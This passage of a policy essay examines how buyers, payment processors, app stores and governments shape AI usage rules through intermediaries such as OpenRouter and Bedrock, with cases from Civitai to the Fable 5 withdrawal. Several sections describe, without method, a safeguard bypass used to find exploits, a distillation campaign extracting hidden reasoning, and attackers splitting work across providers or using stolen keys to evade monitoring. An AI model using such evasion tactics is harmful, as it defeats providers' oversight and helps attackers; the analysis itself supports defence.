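Large buyers also raise standards, particularly on data. GSA's June draft barred contractors from using government data to train models or for other commercial purposes, and required them to report incidents within 72 hours, according to PubK, a government contracting publication. A usage policy that applied these rules to every customer would be stricter than many providers' ordinary terms.

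Security is an older example. Cloud services that handle federal data generally need authorisation under a government programme called FedRAMP, whichever company runs them. Claude received authorisation for the programme's most demanding category in June 2025. Anthropic also went through 18 months of vetting before the Defense Department cleared it to support classified work. The government applied these requirements even though they slowed AI purchases and reduced the number of companies that could compete.

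GSA's clause also covers a model's origin and foreign control. Contractors need not pass those requirements on for models whose weights, code and training data are all public, but this exemption doesn't cover models with only public weights. Many of the most popular models on OpenRouter are Chinese, so a catalogue for federal agencies may be much smaller than a commercial one.

Among private buyers, the closest example is the group of financial firms that helped Anthropic design Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, but they were working with one provider, not setting a rule for all of them. A hospital system or bank could write the same requirements into each of its AI contracts, but such contracts are usually not public.

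These buyers were strict about harm to themselves. Leaked data hurts the government or bank it came from, so both have a reason to pay for protection. This is Winter's argument about company law applied to AI contracts. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance protects people outside the contract and restricts the buyer, which is why the same government could tighten the rules on its data while trying to remove limits on its own conduct. A large buyer will probably raise standards for privacy, security and reliability, but it may lower standards where the provider's rule protects someone else.

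### Whether willing suppliers or the buyer's power lowered the standard

Competition among providers clearly helped the department. Hegseth cited other vendors in his meeting with Amodei, and OpenAI had a deal to announce within hours of the designation. Someone involved in the talks acknowledged to Axios that the fight with Anthropic was useful for setting the tone of the other three negotiations. Altman expected xAI to accept anything, which also shows that a provider considered its rivals' terms when deciding how far to press its own.

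But in February the department did not yet have a good substitute. Of the four models, only Claude was on its classified systems, and a senior official conceded that replacing it would be hugely disruptive. An ordinary customer would have kept negotiating or paid for a slow transition. The department instead made threats that only a government can make, including to bar its contractors from dealing with Anthropic and to use a law that could compel the company to supply the model.

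Events would have gone differently with only one of these causes. A bank with four willing suppliers could have sent the prohibited work to another provider and kept Claude for everything else. The standard for that work would have fallen, but nobody would have tried to cut Anthropic off from other customers. A military with only one possible supplier would have had to accept the limits, build its own model, or try to compel Anthropic despite a lawsuit. It might have won, but more slowly and with less certainty.

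The department's power therefore seems to have been the main reason it demanded a single loose standard and made refusal so damaging. Rival suppliers let it carry on without the company that refused. GSA's experience supports this view, because it could buy from the same companies and still gave up most of what it first asked for.

The comparison is imperfect because civilian agencies have less use for autonomous weapons, so the wording mattered less to GSA. GSA also published its drafts and invited comments, which let companies object together. The military negotiated with each provider privately, so any company that objected had to worry that a competitor would accept. A large buyer's procedure may affect the result as much as the number of suppliers does.

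Within the military, the standard fell mostly because the department replaced a strict provider. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions in autumn 2025, before the threats began, but it kept the last two despite the threats. The replacement was also incomplete. In April, weeks after the designation, news reports cited in the San Francisco case said that the NSA, part of the Defense Department, had begun using Anthropic's Mythos model.

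## When payment companies, app stores and governments press on the intermediary

The Defense Department could insist on its own terms because it could do without any one AI provider. Some companies have similar power over an intermediary because it depends on them. If complaints about some models cause a service to lose card payments or its place in Apple's App Store, it loses customers for every model it offers.

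### Why one tolerant corner can endanger a whole service

When a provider sets a strict rule, an intermediary can usually apply it to that provider's models alone, or drop those models. But a payment processor, the company that handles a merchant's card transactions, deals with the service as a whole. If it objects to 1% of what the service sells, it can stop taking payments for the other 99% too. The processor's rules then apply to the whole service, even though the intermediary's software could easily keep the models apart.

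A calculation of expected revenue shows why a service often gives in. Let *g* be the share of revenue that comes from the disputed material, *p* the chance that the processor cuts off the service if the material stays, and *r* the share of revenue the service could keep after a cut-off, for example by accepting bank transfers. Removing the material costs the service *g*, while keeping it costs *p*(1 − *r*) on average. If only revenue matters, the service should remove the material whenever *p*(1 − *r*) is larger than *g*.

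Suppose the material brings in 2% of a service's revenue, and the service could keep 20% of its revenue if it were cut off. A 5% chance of a cut-off then costs it 4% of revenue on average, which is more than the 2% it would lose by removing the material. If the material brought in half its revenue, removal would cost more than keeping it unless the chance of a cut-off exceeded 62.5%. General-purpose services should therefore give in quickly, while specialised ones have more reason to resist.

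A law can have the same effect if it makes the whole company answerable for what one model produces.

### Civitai's lost card payments

Civitai is a website where people share image models and use them to generate pictures, many of them pornographic. In spring 2025 it banned depictions of incest, self-harm and some fetishes under pressure from payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. It also banned images of hypnosis and of guns pointed at people. Content showing real people could stay, but it could no longer earn money and became harder to find.

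These changes did not satisfy the processor. Civitai announced in *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) that users would soon be unable to buy memberships or the site's currency by card. The processor then left a day early, without warning. Civitai said that some payment companies treat generative AI sites as high risk, especially those that allow user-generated adult content, even when it is legal and moderated.

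When users asked why Civitai did not undo the new rules, it replied that specialist payment processors had required the rules before they would discuss taking over. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) then announced the removal of every model and image of a real person, including non-sexual images, as a condition for continuing those talks. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that Civitai also cited new laws in the United States and Europe, so the processors may not have been the only cause.

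Tensor.Art, a similar site, restricted pornographic and celebrity models under the same kind of pressure, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. The site called the restrictions temporary.

Civitai later began running two sites, so the processor's rule no longer covered everything it offered. Civitai Green has stricter rules and takes cards through Stripe. Civitai.com, which the company calls its "freedom-first platform", is more permissive, but its users have to pay in other ways. Some restrictions still apply there. For example, users can no longer pay for sexual images with the free currency they earn. An aggregator under similar pressure could move its most permissive models to a separate service.

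Civitai reacted differently when the pressure came from a model's developer. In July 2025 Stability AI banned the use of its models to make sexually explicit content. Civitai announced in *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) that it was removing Stability AI's core models from its image generator. It did not extend the ban to other developers' models. Civitai could manage without Stability AI much more easily than without card payments.

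### Steam and itch.io

Two video game shops went through something similar that summer. On July 11, 2025, the Australian campaign group Collective Shout published a letter urging PayPal, Visa, Mastercard and others to stop processing payments for platforms that hosted games about rape, incest and child sexual abuse. 404 Media reports that Valve's shop, Steam, changed its rules four days later.

The new rule in Valve's *Onboarding* instructions for developers prohibits content that may violate the standards of Steam's payment processors, card networks, banks or internet network providers. It applies to the whole catalogue but gives developers little detail about those standards. PC Gamer's *Valve confirms credit card companies pressured it to delist certain adult games* quotes Valve as saying it removed games already on sale because losing payment methods would prevent customers from buying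 other games on Steam. Valve did not name the games, though many of those that disappeared at the time had incest themes.

On July 23 the smaller shop itch.io went much further and hid all its adult content from search and browsing. Its *Update on NSFW content* (2025) explains the difference. Valve approves every page before it goes on sale, so it could find the games that the processors might object to. Anyone can publish on itch.io, which had more than two million pages and could not trust creators to label them accurately. It also had less power to resist the processors. Without PayPal, it could not have paid many of its creators, including those who had never made an adult game.

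About a week later, itch.io began restoring free adult games. Creators had to tick a box that turned off payments, according to Engadget's *Itch.io starts reindexing free NSFW content*. Paid games were to return more slowly, and itch.io planned to remove some pages permanently. Customers who already owned a hidden game could still download it.

It is hard to tell who set the rule. Mastercard's *Clarifying recent headlines on gaming content* (2025) says the company had not required any restrictions and allows all lawful purchases. Valve replied that Mastercard had refused to speak to it directly. GamingOnLinux's *Mastercard release a statement about game stores, payment processors and adult content* (2025) reports that the processors had rejected Valve's policy of selling any legal game, citing a Mastercard rule and the risk to Mastercard's brand. Stripe told itch.io that its banking partners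 prevented it from supporting sexually explicit content, even though card networks generally allow it. GamingOnLinux's *itch.io to reindex free adult content* (2025) reports that Stripe hoped to support such content in future.

These accounts may all be true. A card network can allow lawful purchases and still penalise banks for business that damages its brand, and each bank and processor may then be more cautious than the network requires. The shop at the end of the chain faces a stricter rule than any of these companies says it set, and it has nobody to appeal to.

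Stripe's position matters for AI models because Stripe now owns OpenRouter, whose June 2026 enterprise agreement had no specific rule on sexual content. If Stripe's banks treated erotic text from a model as they treated adult games, OpenRouter might have to prohibit it on every model. The banks may treat it differently, since OpenRouter sells general access to models rather than explicit material. But by the calculation above, OpenRouter would have little reason to resist a ban on erotic roleplay, because so much of its traffic is programming.

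### Apple's private threat to Grok

App stores have similar power over consumer apps. In January 2026, during the scandal over Grok's sexualised images, three senators asked Apple and Google to remove Grok and the social network X from their stores, according to *Wyden, Markey and Lujan urge Apple and Google to remove X*, from Senator Wyden's office.

Apple left X and Grok in its store but privately demanded changes. The Next Web describes a letter in which Apple later explained its actions to the senators. After reviewing updates to both apps, Apple decided that X had "substantially resolved its violations" but Grok had not. It rejected the Grok update and warned that it could remove the app. Apple approved a later version after judging that Grok had "substantially improved", as quoted in Mediaite's *Apple Threatened to Drop Elon Musk’s Grok From App Store*.

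Apple judged each app as a whole. If it did the same with an app offering ten companies' image models, the worst model could put the other nine at risk. The developer would probably drop that model or filter all ten. xAI could not drop Grok, so it had to change the product.

Apple gave xAI several attempts to meet its standard, whereas Civitai's payment processor stopped serving the site even after it had changed its rules. But Apple made its demands in private, which made its standard hard for other developers to learn from. It also enforced the standard unevenly. *Letter to Apple re Nudify Apps* (2026), sent by Senator Ossoff's office in April, cites a Mashable article about an investigation that found dozens of apps for making fake nude images in Apple's and Google's stores. Senators rarely write letters about small apps, and an app store's threat does little about apps the store has not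 examined.

### Screening every model for child abuse material

Bedrock's record-keeping rules vary by model, but its screening for child sexual abuse material applies to every model. The documentation for AWS's European cloud describes automated checks on images that customers send to models and images that models produce. If Bedrock detects apparent abuse material, it may block the request and return an error. AWS may then store the image, have someone review it and report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearinghouse for such reports.

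American law only partly explains why AWS screens every model for child abuse material. The law requires online services to report apparent abuse material they know about, but not to search for it. Possessing such images is also a crime whichever model made them, and no legitimate customer would leave because of the checks. Every major provider already prohibits the material, so a common rule imposes no new restriction on them.

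The screening therefore adds a safeguard but, in practice, no new prohibition. It matters most for open-weight models, whose developers cannot see how Bedrock's customers use them. OpenRouter screens written material, but Bedrock's documentation describes checks on images and does not show that Bedrock screens text too.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department sent it a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic announced the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), that it was disabling both models for everyone. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

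The letter was addressed only to Anthropic, but it affected the intermediaries within hours. AWS withdrew the models in all regions at Anthropic's request, according to the service notice in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). GitHub suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot. Neither company removed other Claude models.

The rule was about foreigners, but the withdrawal also cut off Americans because Anthropic and its partners could not tell the two groups apart. The rest of the catalogue stayed available because it was easy to separate one model from another.

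The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around the model's safeguards and used it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. An intermediary can evidently affect the rules on competing platforms if a government acts on its findings.

Anthropic argued that the response was disproportionate. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit. If so, users could still get everything in the Amazon report from other models, and the withdrawal did not raise the effective standard for those tasks. The government may have worried more about what else the technique could unlock, but Anthropic said the letter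 gave no details of the government's concern.

Commerce allowed a group of trusted American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and withdrew the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1. Anthropic had said only that the cloud platforms would follow as quickly as possible, but Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) found it working on Bedrock the same day.

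The model returned with a stricter safeguard, a new classifier Anthropic had trained that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards. The directive ended in less than three weeks, but some of the measures Anthropic took to end it remained in effect afterward.

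Commerce's power to issue the directive is doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites official opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 advising that remote access to cloud software is not an export. A bill then before Congress would have given Commerce authority over remote access, which suggests that its supporters thought the department lacked it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a user sees a model's answers but not its weights, so the technology itself has arguably not been transferred. Commerce could reply that foreign companies can copy much of a model's ability through distillation. That is a real concern, but the same essay notes that the rules do not treat theoretical or potential access to technology as a release.

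One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued on June 23. According to S&P Global (2026), the head of Commerce's export-control bureau later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to. Mayer Brown warns that Commerce's theory, if it holds, could apply to any company that offers AI products through the cloud. An intermediary might then need to check its users' nationality, and it would probably do so once for its whole service.

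### What the EU's AI Act requires of a reseller

The European Union's AI Act places few duties on an intermediary that only resells models. It places the obligations for general-purpose models on their providers, which must document the models and adopt a copyright policy. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks.

The Act defines a *distributor* as a company that makes an AI *system* available in the EU. It treats a model as a component that becomes a system only when someone adds other parts, such as a user interface, so a company that resells plain API access seems to fall outside the definition. Even distributors have specific duties only for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. They must check that the system carries the required mark and documents, and must not sell it if they have reason to believe it breaks the rules.

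An intermediary takes on more responsibility when it builds something of its own. Quora's app Poe, for example, probably counts as the provider of an AI system and would have to tell people they are talking to an AI. A company that substantially modifies a model may become the provider of the modified version.

The Act therefore puts little pressure on a pure reseller to adopt one strict rule for every model. It is more likely to affect intermediaries through providers. The European Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and a withdrawal could spread to every platform, as Fable 5's did. A withdrawal would work poorly for an open-weight model, because companies that had already downloaded it could keep running their copies.

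### Removing too much and moving users elsewhere

Critics of this kind of pressure argue that services remove far more than anyone asked, and that users then move to places with less supervision. The first criticism is well supported. itch.io hid every adult game because it could not find the ones its processors objected to. Civitai removed harmless pictures of celebrities along with the models used to make fake pornography of them.

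How much a service removes in error depends partly on how well it can sort its catalogue. Model aggregators can do this better than itch.io could, because they know which model handles each request and can test what each model produces. But they know much less about what people write to those models. A rule against a few kinds of erotic fiction could still lead an aggregator to block all erotic fiction, because a crude filter costs less than a precise one.

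The best evidence of displacement comes from Civitai. After Civitai signalled that its rules would change, users began organising on the chat service Discord to save copies of models, and they stepped up the effort when it announced the ban on models of real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that more than 5,000 of the banned models had moved to Hugging Face, a much larger platform for sharing AI tools and one of the industry's best-known companies.

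Fewer people may have used the banned models after the ban, even if copies remained available. Civitai had offered an audience and an image generator on the same site, while someone who found a model on Hugging Face would probably have had to run it with other software. 404 Media also reported that creators were running out of easy places to host such models. The ban may therefore have stopped casual users but done little to stop determined ones. Testing this would require download figures from both sites before and after the ban, and a count of the copies users kept on their own computers.

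Whoever cuts off a service can also lose their influence over it. After Civitai's payment processor dropped the site, the processor had nothing left to threaten it with, and Civitai turned to cryptocurrency and bank transfers. Civitai kept its new rules only because it wanted another processor to accept it, and a service that gave up on cards altogether would not have had that reason to keep them.

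The reported demands from payment companies concerned sexual content and other images that could embarrass them, and none concerned help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Their pressure can make an intermediary much stricter about erotic fiction without changing its rules on more dangerous uses.

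## Whether rules are still enforced after passing through an intermediary

A rule has little effect unless someone notices when people break it. A provider that sells its model directly can look for violations itself. When people reach the model through an intermediary, the provider often knows less about them, and the intermediary may not check for violations. Enforcement can then weaken even if the written policies don't change.

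### What a provider can no longer see

OpenRouter's enterprise agreement allows a business to build the service into products for its own customers. A single account may therefore carry requests from thousands of people the provider cannot identify. If one of them keeps asking for help with fraud, the provider may see only a busy account whose requests are mostly harmless. The provider can suspend the account, which cuts off everyone else using the product, or ask the business to find the person responsible.

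Some customers use OpenRouter with an API key from the provider, so the provider at least knows which business it is dealing with. Otherwise, the provider relies on what OpenRouter tells it.

The provider also loses much of its ability to link one person's activity across accounts. Someone it has banned can return through an app, and a person who uses three apps may look like three unrelated customers. This makes it harder to find misuse that someone has deliberately spread over many small requests.

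On Bedrock, model providers don't see customers' content, but AWS may use automated checks to look for violations of the providers' terms as well as its own. AWS earns money from customers' use, which gives it a reason to be lenient, but it also needs providers to keep supplying models. AWS doesn't report in its documentation how many violations it finds, so outsiders can't tell how strictly it enforces other companies' rules.

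### What an intermediary could see

Fraudsters might use one provider's model to write messages, a second to translate them and a third to make pictures for a fake website. Each provider would see a fairly ordinary request. If the fraudsters used one aggregator account for all three tasks, only the aggregator could see the whole operation. It could also notice a customer who resends a refused request to one model after another.

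That second pattern would be weak evidence of misuse, because a fallback list can produce it automatically and a hospital following AWS's advice to compare models' refusals would produce it too. To identify misuse, an intermediary would have to look at what the requests were about, and many customers have paid it not to do that.

It is unclear whether any intermediary looks for misuse across providers. OpenRouter assigns topics to prompts, but its enterprise agreement lets it use those topics only for statistics such as its public rankings. The agreement also lets OpenRouter record which models a customer used and from which IP addresses, and it mentions violations that OpenRouter itself detects. OpenRouter could therefore do some monitoring across providers, but the agreement does not describe any.

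AWS's page on abuse detection doesn't mention such comparisons either. Apart from screening for child abuse material, it describes what AWS stores and checks for particular models. A customer who split a harmful project between Claude and an open-weight model on Bedrock might leave records of only the Claude half.

### How restrictions disappear from open models

The restrictions on an open-weight model depend on everyone who modifies or shares it to pass on its licence. Two studies from 2025 measured how often licences change when models are modified or shared.

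In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected the public descriptions of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. They identified 320,065 pairs in which one model was derived from the other, and compared the licence labels within each pair. The labels differed in about 48,000 pairs (14.98%).

They then ordered the 20 most common licences so that as many changes as possible ran in the same direction, and 84% did. The licence for Google's Gemma models came first. It restricts sexually explicit uses and requires anyone who passes on a Gemma model, or a model derived from one, to include the agreement. Developers who changed this licence most often replaced it with Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain neither condition.

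The 84% is not the share of changes that removed restrictions, because some licences come before more restrictive ones in the order. The MIT licence, for example, comes before one of Meta's Llama licences. But most licences near the beginning restrict use and most near the end don't, so the general direction is toward fewer restrictions.

The 14.98% may understate how often usage restrictions disappear, because many of the original models had none. More than 60% of the licences that developers reported on Hugging Face were permissive, especially Apache 2.0 and MIT. The rate among models that did have usage restrictions could be considerably higher.

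Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, followed models into the software that people build with them. They gathered data on 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models up to April 2025, and selected 9,112 models with more than 20 "likes". They then searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for Python programs that named one of these models. After checking that each program ran the model and did not just mention it in a comment, they had 136,375 projects. They used a scanner to identify each project's licences and compared these with the model's, using rules they had written.

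The researchers counted licence conflicts in 128,568 (35.5%) of the 362,424 links between a model and a project for which they could compare licences. In about 85% of the conflicts, the model had a licence written for machine learning, which typically restricts use, while the project had a permissive licence. Only 0.4% of the projects built on models with machine-learning licences kept a licence of that kind.

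The 35.5% depends heavily on how Jewitt and colleagues defined a conflict. When they applied two existing sets of compatibility rules to the same stage, they got 3.2% and 1.1%. They argue that rules designed for ordinary software miss the restrictions in AI licences, which is plausible. But their own figure probably counts some developers who did nothing wrong. If a program downloads the model from Hugging Face when someone runs it, the project's licence covers only the program's code, and that person still receives the model under its original terms.

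Neither study looked at what people did with the models, so the figure is better evidence that restrictions stop being passed on than that developers break them. A developer who drops a ban on military use may be building something with no military purpose, such as a recipe app.

Jewitt and colleagues also made a preliminary check of projects that use proprietary models through an API, and found that 81.5% had permissive licences. The missing terms matter less here, because anyone who copies such a project generally needs an account with the provider or an intermediary to run it, and has to accept that company's terms to get one.

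These findings are a problem for pass-through, because an intermediary can pass on only the rules it knows about. If a developer modifies a Gemma model and labels the result MIT, an aggregator that relies on the label will tell customers they may use the model for anything. Google's restrictions may still be legally binding, but the customers will probably never see them.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that models licensed with usage policies had been making up a growing share of downloads from Hugging Face, replacing models with unrestricted licences. This does not mean that the rules reached the people who used software built on those models.

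### How a safety rule for one company can backfire

If restrictions disappear on the way to the user, a regulator might set a minimum safety standard for the company closest to the user. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, used game theory to show that such a standard can make the final product less safe.

Their model has a regulator and two companies. One company, the generalist, develops a general-purpose AI model. The other, the specialist, adapts it for a particular field, such as medicine. They act in this order:

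1. The regulator announces a minimum safety level for the generalist, the specialist or both.
2. The two companies agree how to split the revenue.
3. The generalist decides how safe to make its model.
4. The specialist decides how much safety to add.
5. The product goes on sale, and the companies split what it earns.

Either company can also walk away, leaving both with nothing. In the simplest version, safety is a single number and customers pay more for a safer product. Suppose revenue equals the final safety level, the companies split it equally, and each spends the square of the safety it adds. Adding 0.1 costs 0.01, but adding 0.4 costs 0.16.

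Without regulation, the generalist adds 0.25 to the product's safety and stops, because any further safety would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The specialist does the same, so the product's safety reaches 0.50. Each company receives 0.25 in revenue and spends about 0.06 on safety, for a profit of about 0.19.

Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist's finished product to reach a safety level of 0.40, when it already reaches 0.50. The generalist can now invest nothing in safety and leave the specialist to reach 0.40 alone. The specialist still takes part because it pays 0.16 and receives 0.20, a profit of 0.04. The generalist pays nothing and receives 0.20, slightly more than it earned before, so it stops investing and the product's safety falls to 0.40.

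The table applies the paper's formulas to several rules, with revenue always split equally.

| Rule | Generalist adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Specialist must reach 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Specialist must reach 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Specialist must reach 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
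| Generalist must reach 0.50 and specialist 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A very weak rule changes nothing. If the minimum is 0.30, the generalist would receive only 0.15 by leaving all the work to the specialist, so it prefers to keep investing. With these numbers, the rule makes the product less safe if the minimum is above 0.375 but below the 0.50 the companies would have reached without it. A minimum of 0.60 makes the product safer, but the specialist spends its entire share of the revenue on complying.

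More generally, the paper proves that for costs of this form, some minimum below the unregulated safety level lowers safety if it applies only to the specialist, as long as both companies receive some of the revenue. The split does not have to be equal. In the paper's own example, the companies negotiate a new split after the regulator announces a minimum of 0.49, and safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

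Regulating both companies can leave both better off, as in the table's last row. Each would gain if the other invested more, but neither can trust the other to do so, because each can increase its own profit by cutting back. A rule that binds both solves this problem, which may help explain why some AI companies ask for regulation.

The model is theoretical, and the paper doesn't test it on real companies. The model assumes that customers pay for safety. If they don't, companies have little reason to invest in safety without a rule, so there is little safety for a weak rule to reduce. A weak rule is therefore more likely to backfire for things customers value, such as reliability and privacy, than for preventing fraud against strangers.

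In the model, the specialist also improves the product, whereas an aggregator that only resells access does not. The closest real case to the specialist is a company that builds a medical or legal app on someone else's AI model. The EU's AI Act reduces the risk that regulation will backfire by placing duties on the developers of general-purpose models as well as on companies that build high-risk systems. GSA's March draft clause put much more of the burden on the seller, but it also set requirements for the provider's conduct, so it was not a case of regulating only the specialist.

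### Misuse across providers and resold access

Providers' threat reports are a poor guide to misuse that involves several companies' models, because each provider mostly sees how its own models are used. The law firm Mishcon de Reya noted that sophisticated attackers may deliberately use open models or other providers to avoid Anthropic's monitoring, so a report on Anthropic's first year of threat intelligence probably understates what the most capable attackers do. An attacker who used Claude for only one stage of an operation might appear in such a report as a minor case, or not at all.

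OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, 2026, describes an operation that may have affected more than one company's models. The operators tried to extract the hidden reasoning that OpenAI's models produce before they answer. OpenAI traced the activity back to the first week of July and said it was consistent with an attempt to train or improve another model, which would not necessarily have OpenAI's safeguards.

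This case shows that a provider can connect related activity on its own models, but not that it could do so if the operators split their work among several providers. Few such cases have been publicly documented, which is only weak evidence that they are rare, because any one provider would find them hard to detect.

There is better evidence that attackers buy access from unauthorized resellers. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that on November 24 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity agency, warned that it had seen an increase since September in attacks by people using AI agents. The NCSC attributed the attacks' low cost largely to widely available attack software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

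The NCSC's warning, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, concerned speed and scale more than new abilities. The agency said the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. As Martin reports it, the warning doesn't separate attacks that used open models from those that used resold access. The two call for different responses, because a provider can close a reseller's account but cannot recall a downloaded model.

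The security company Rapid7 describes a criminal market that includes stolen AI accounts, hijacked API keys, and open-weight models that sellers run for their customers. Rapid7 sells protection against such threats, so it has an interest in making them sound serious. But it also calls the market volatile and prone to hype, and says some products are just public models resold at inflated prices.

When someone buys access through an illegal reseller, the model still refuses what its provider trained it to refuse, and the classifiers still check each request. The provider mainly loses the ability to tell customers apart. Someone whose account the provider has closed can buy access again from the reseller, and the records point to the reseller or to the victim whose key the reseller stole. If the stolen account belongs to a security firm that the provider has approved for looser safeguards, the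 buyer may get those too.

An illegal reseller can also look much like a successful app to a provider, since both send many people's requests through one account. OpenRouter's enterprise agreement bans customers from reselling the service but allows them to offer it to their own customers. Applying this distinction requires knowing what the customer is selling.

### Customer checks, shared reports and suspensions

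Companies already use several measures against these problems. Most of the evidence for these measures is contract terms, which show what a company may do but not how often it does so or whether the measures work.

Some providers and intermediaries check who their customers are, as Anthropic's terms on Bedrock allow. OpenAI's new approval requirement gives it clearer grounds for closing an unauthorised reseller's account. If AWS detects a possible violation, it may email the account holder to ask how they are using Bedrock and can suspend customers who don't reply.

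These checks should deter people who need to use their real names. They do much less against someone with a stolen account, because the name on it belongs to a legitimate customer. An email could still help if it alerts the victim to activity they don't recognise.

If companies shared information, each could see some of what it now misses. Information about a technique is the easiest to share because it need not identify anyone. Anthropic trained a classifier after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's protections, and this is the clearest evidence that any of these measures improved a safeguard. OpenAI gave other providers a chance to look for similar activity by publishing its account of the distillation campaign.

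Sharing customers' names would be more useful against people who move from one provider to another, but it would also spread mistakes. Suppose a provider has 100,000 customers, of whom 100 are misusing its model. Its monitoring catches 90 of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the rest, or 999 people, so only about 8% of the flagged customers have done anything wrong. If every other provider automatically banned everyone flagged, those 999 innocent customers would lose access to all the providers' models. To avoid this, providers would need to have someone review the evidence before sharing it, which is slower and raises more privacy problems.

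OpenRouter can suspend a customer whom a provider reports, but its agreement doesn't require it to tell the customer's other providers. AWS can suspend a customer from one model or from all of Bedrock, so a customer who violates one provider's terms can lose access to every provider's models there.

Suspension works best when the company that breaks the rules is the one that loses access. If the offender is one user of an app, the provider or intermediary has to rely on the app's developer to remove that user, and the threat of suspending the whole app gives the developer a strong reason to do so. The threat is weaker if people can easily come back after a suspension. OpenRouter's enterprise agreement lets a company's staff continue as individual users after the agreement ends if they accept OpenRouter's ordinary terms. It makes no explicit exception for a company removed for breaking the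 rules, although OpenRouter could presumably refuse to serve its staff.

None of this helps much with open-weight models that people run themselves. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) concludes that a developer who needs later users to follow its licence should add contract terms or gated access, which requires people to apply or accept conditions before they can download the model. Gating records who downloaded the model from the developer, but it can't stop them from passing it on.

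The same paper recommends that Hugging Face and GitHub automatically display the licences of the models and datasets that a project builds on, and warn users when those licences conflict. The main obstacle is missing information, since developers declare the training datasets for only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face. Where the licences are known, Jewitt and colleagues' prototype could suggest a compatible licence for 86.4% of the conflicts between models and software projects. Such tools would show many of the lost restrictions to developers who want to comply, but a developer who had removed restrictions on purpose could ignore the suggestion.
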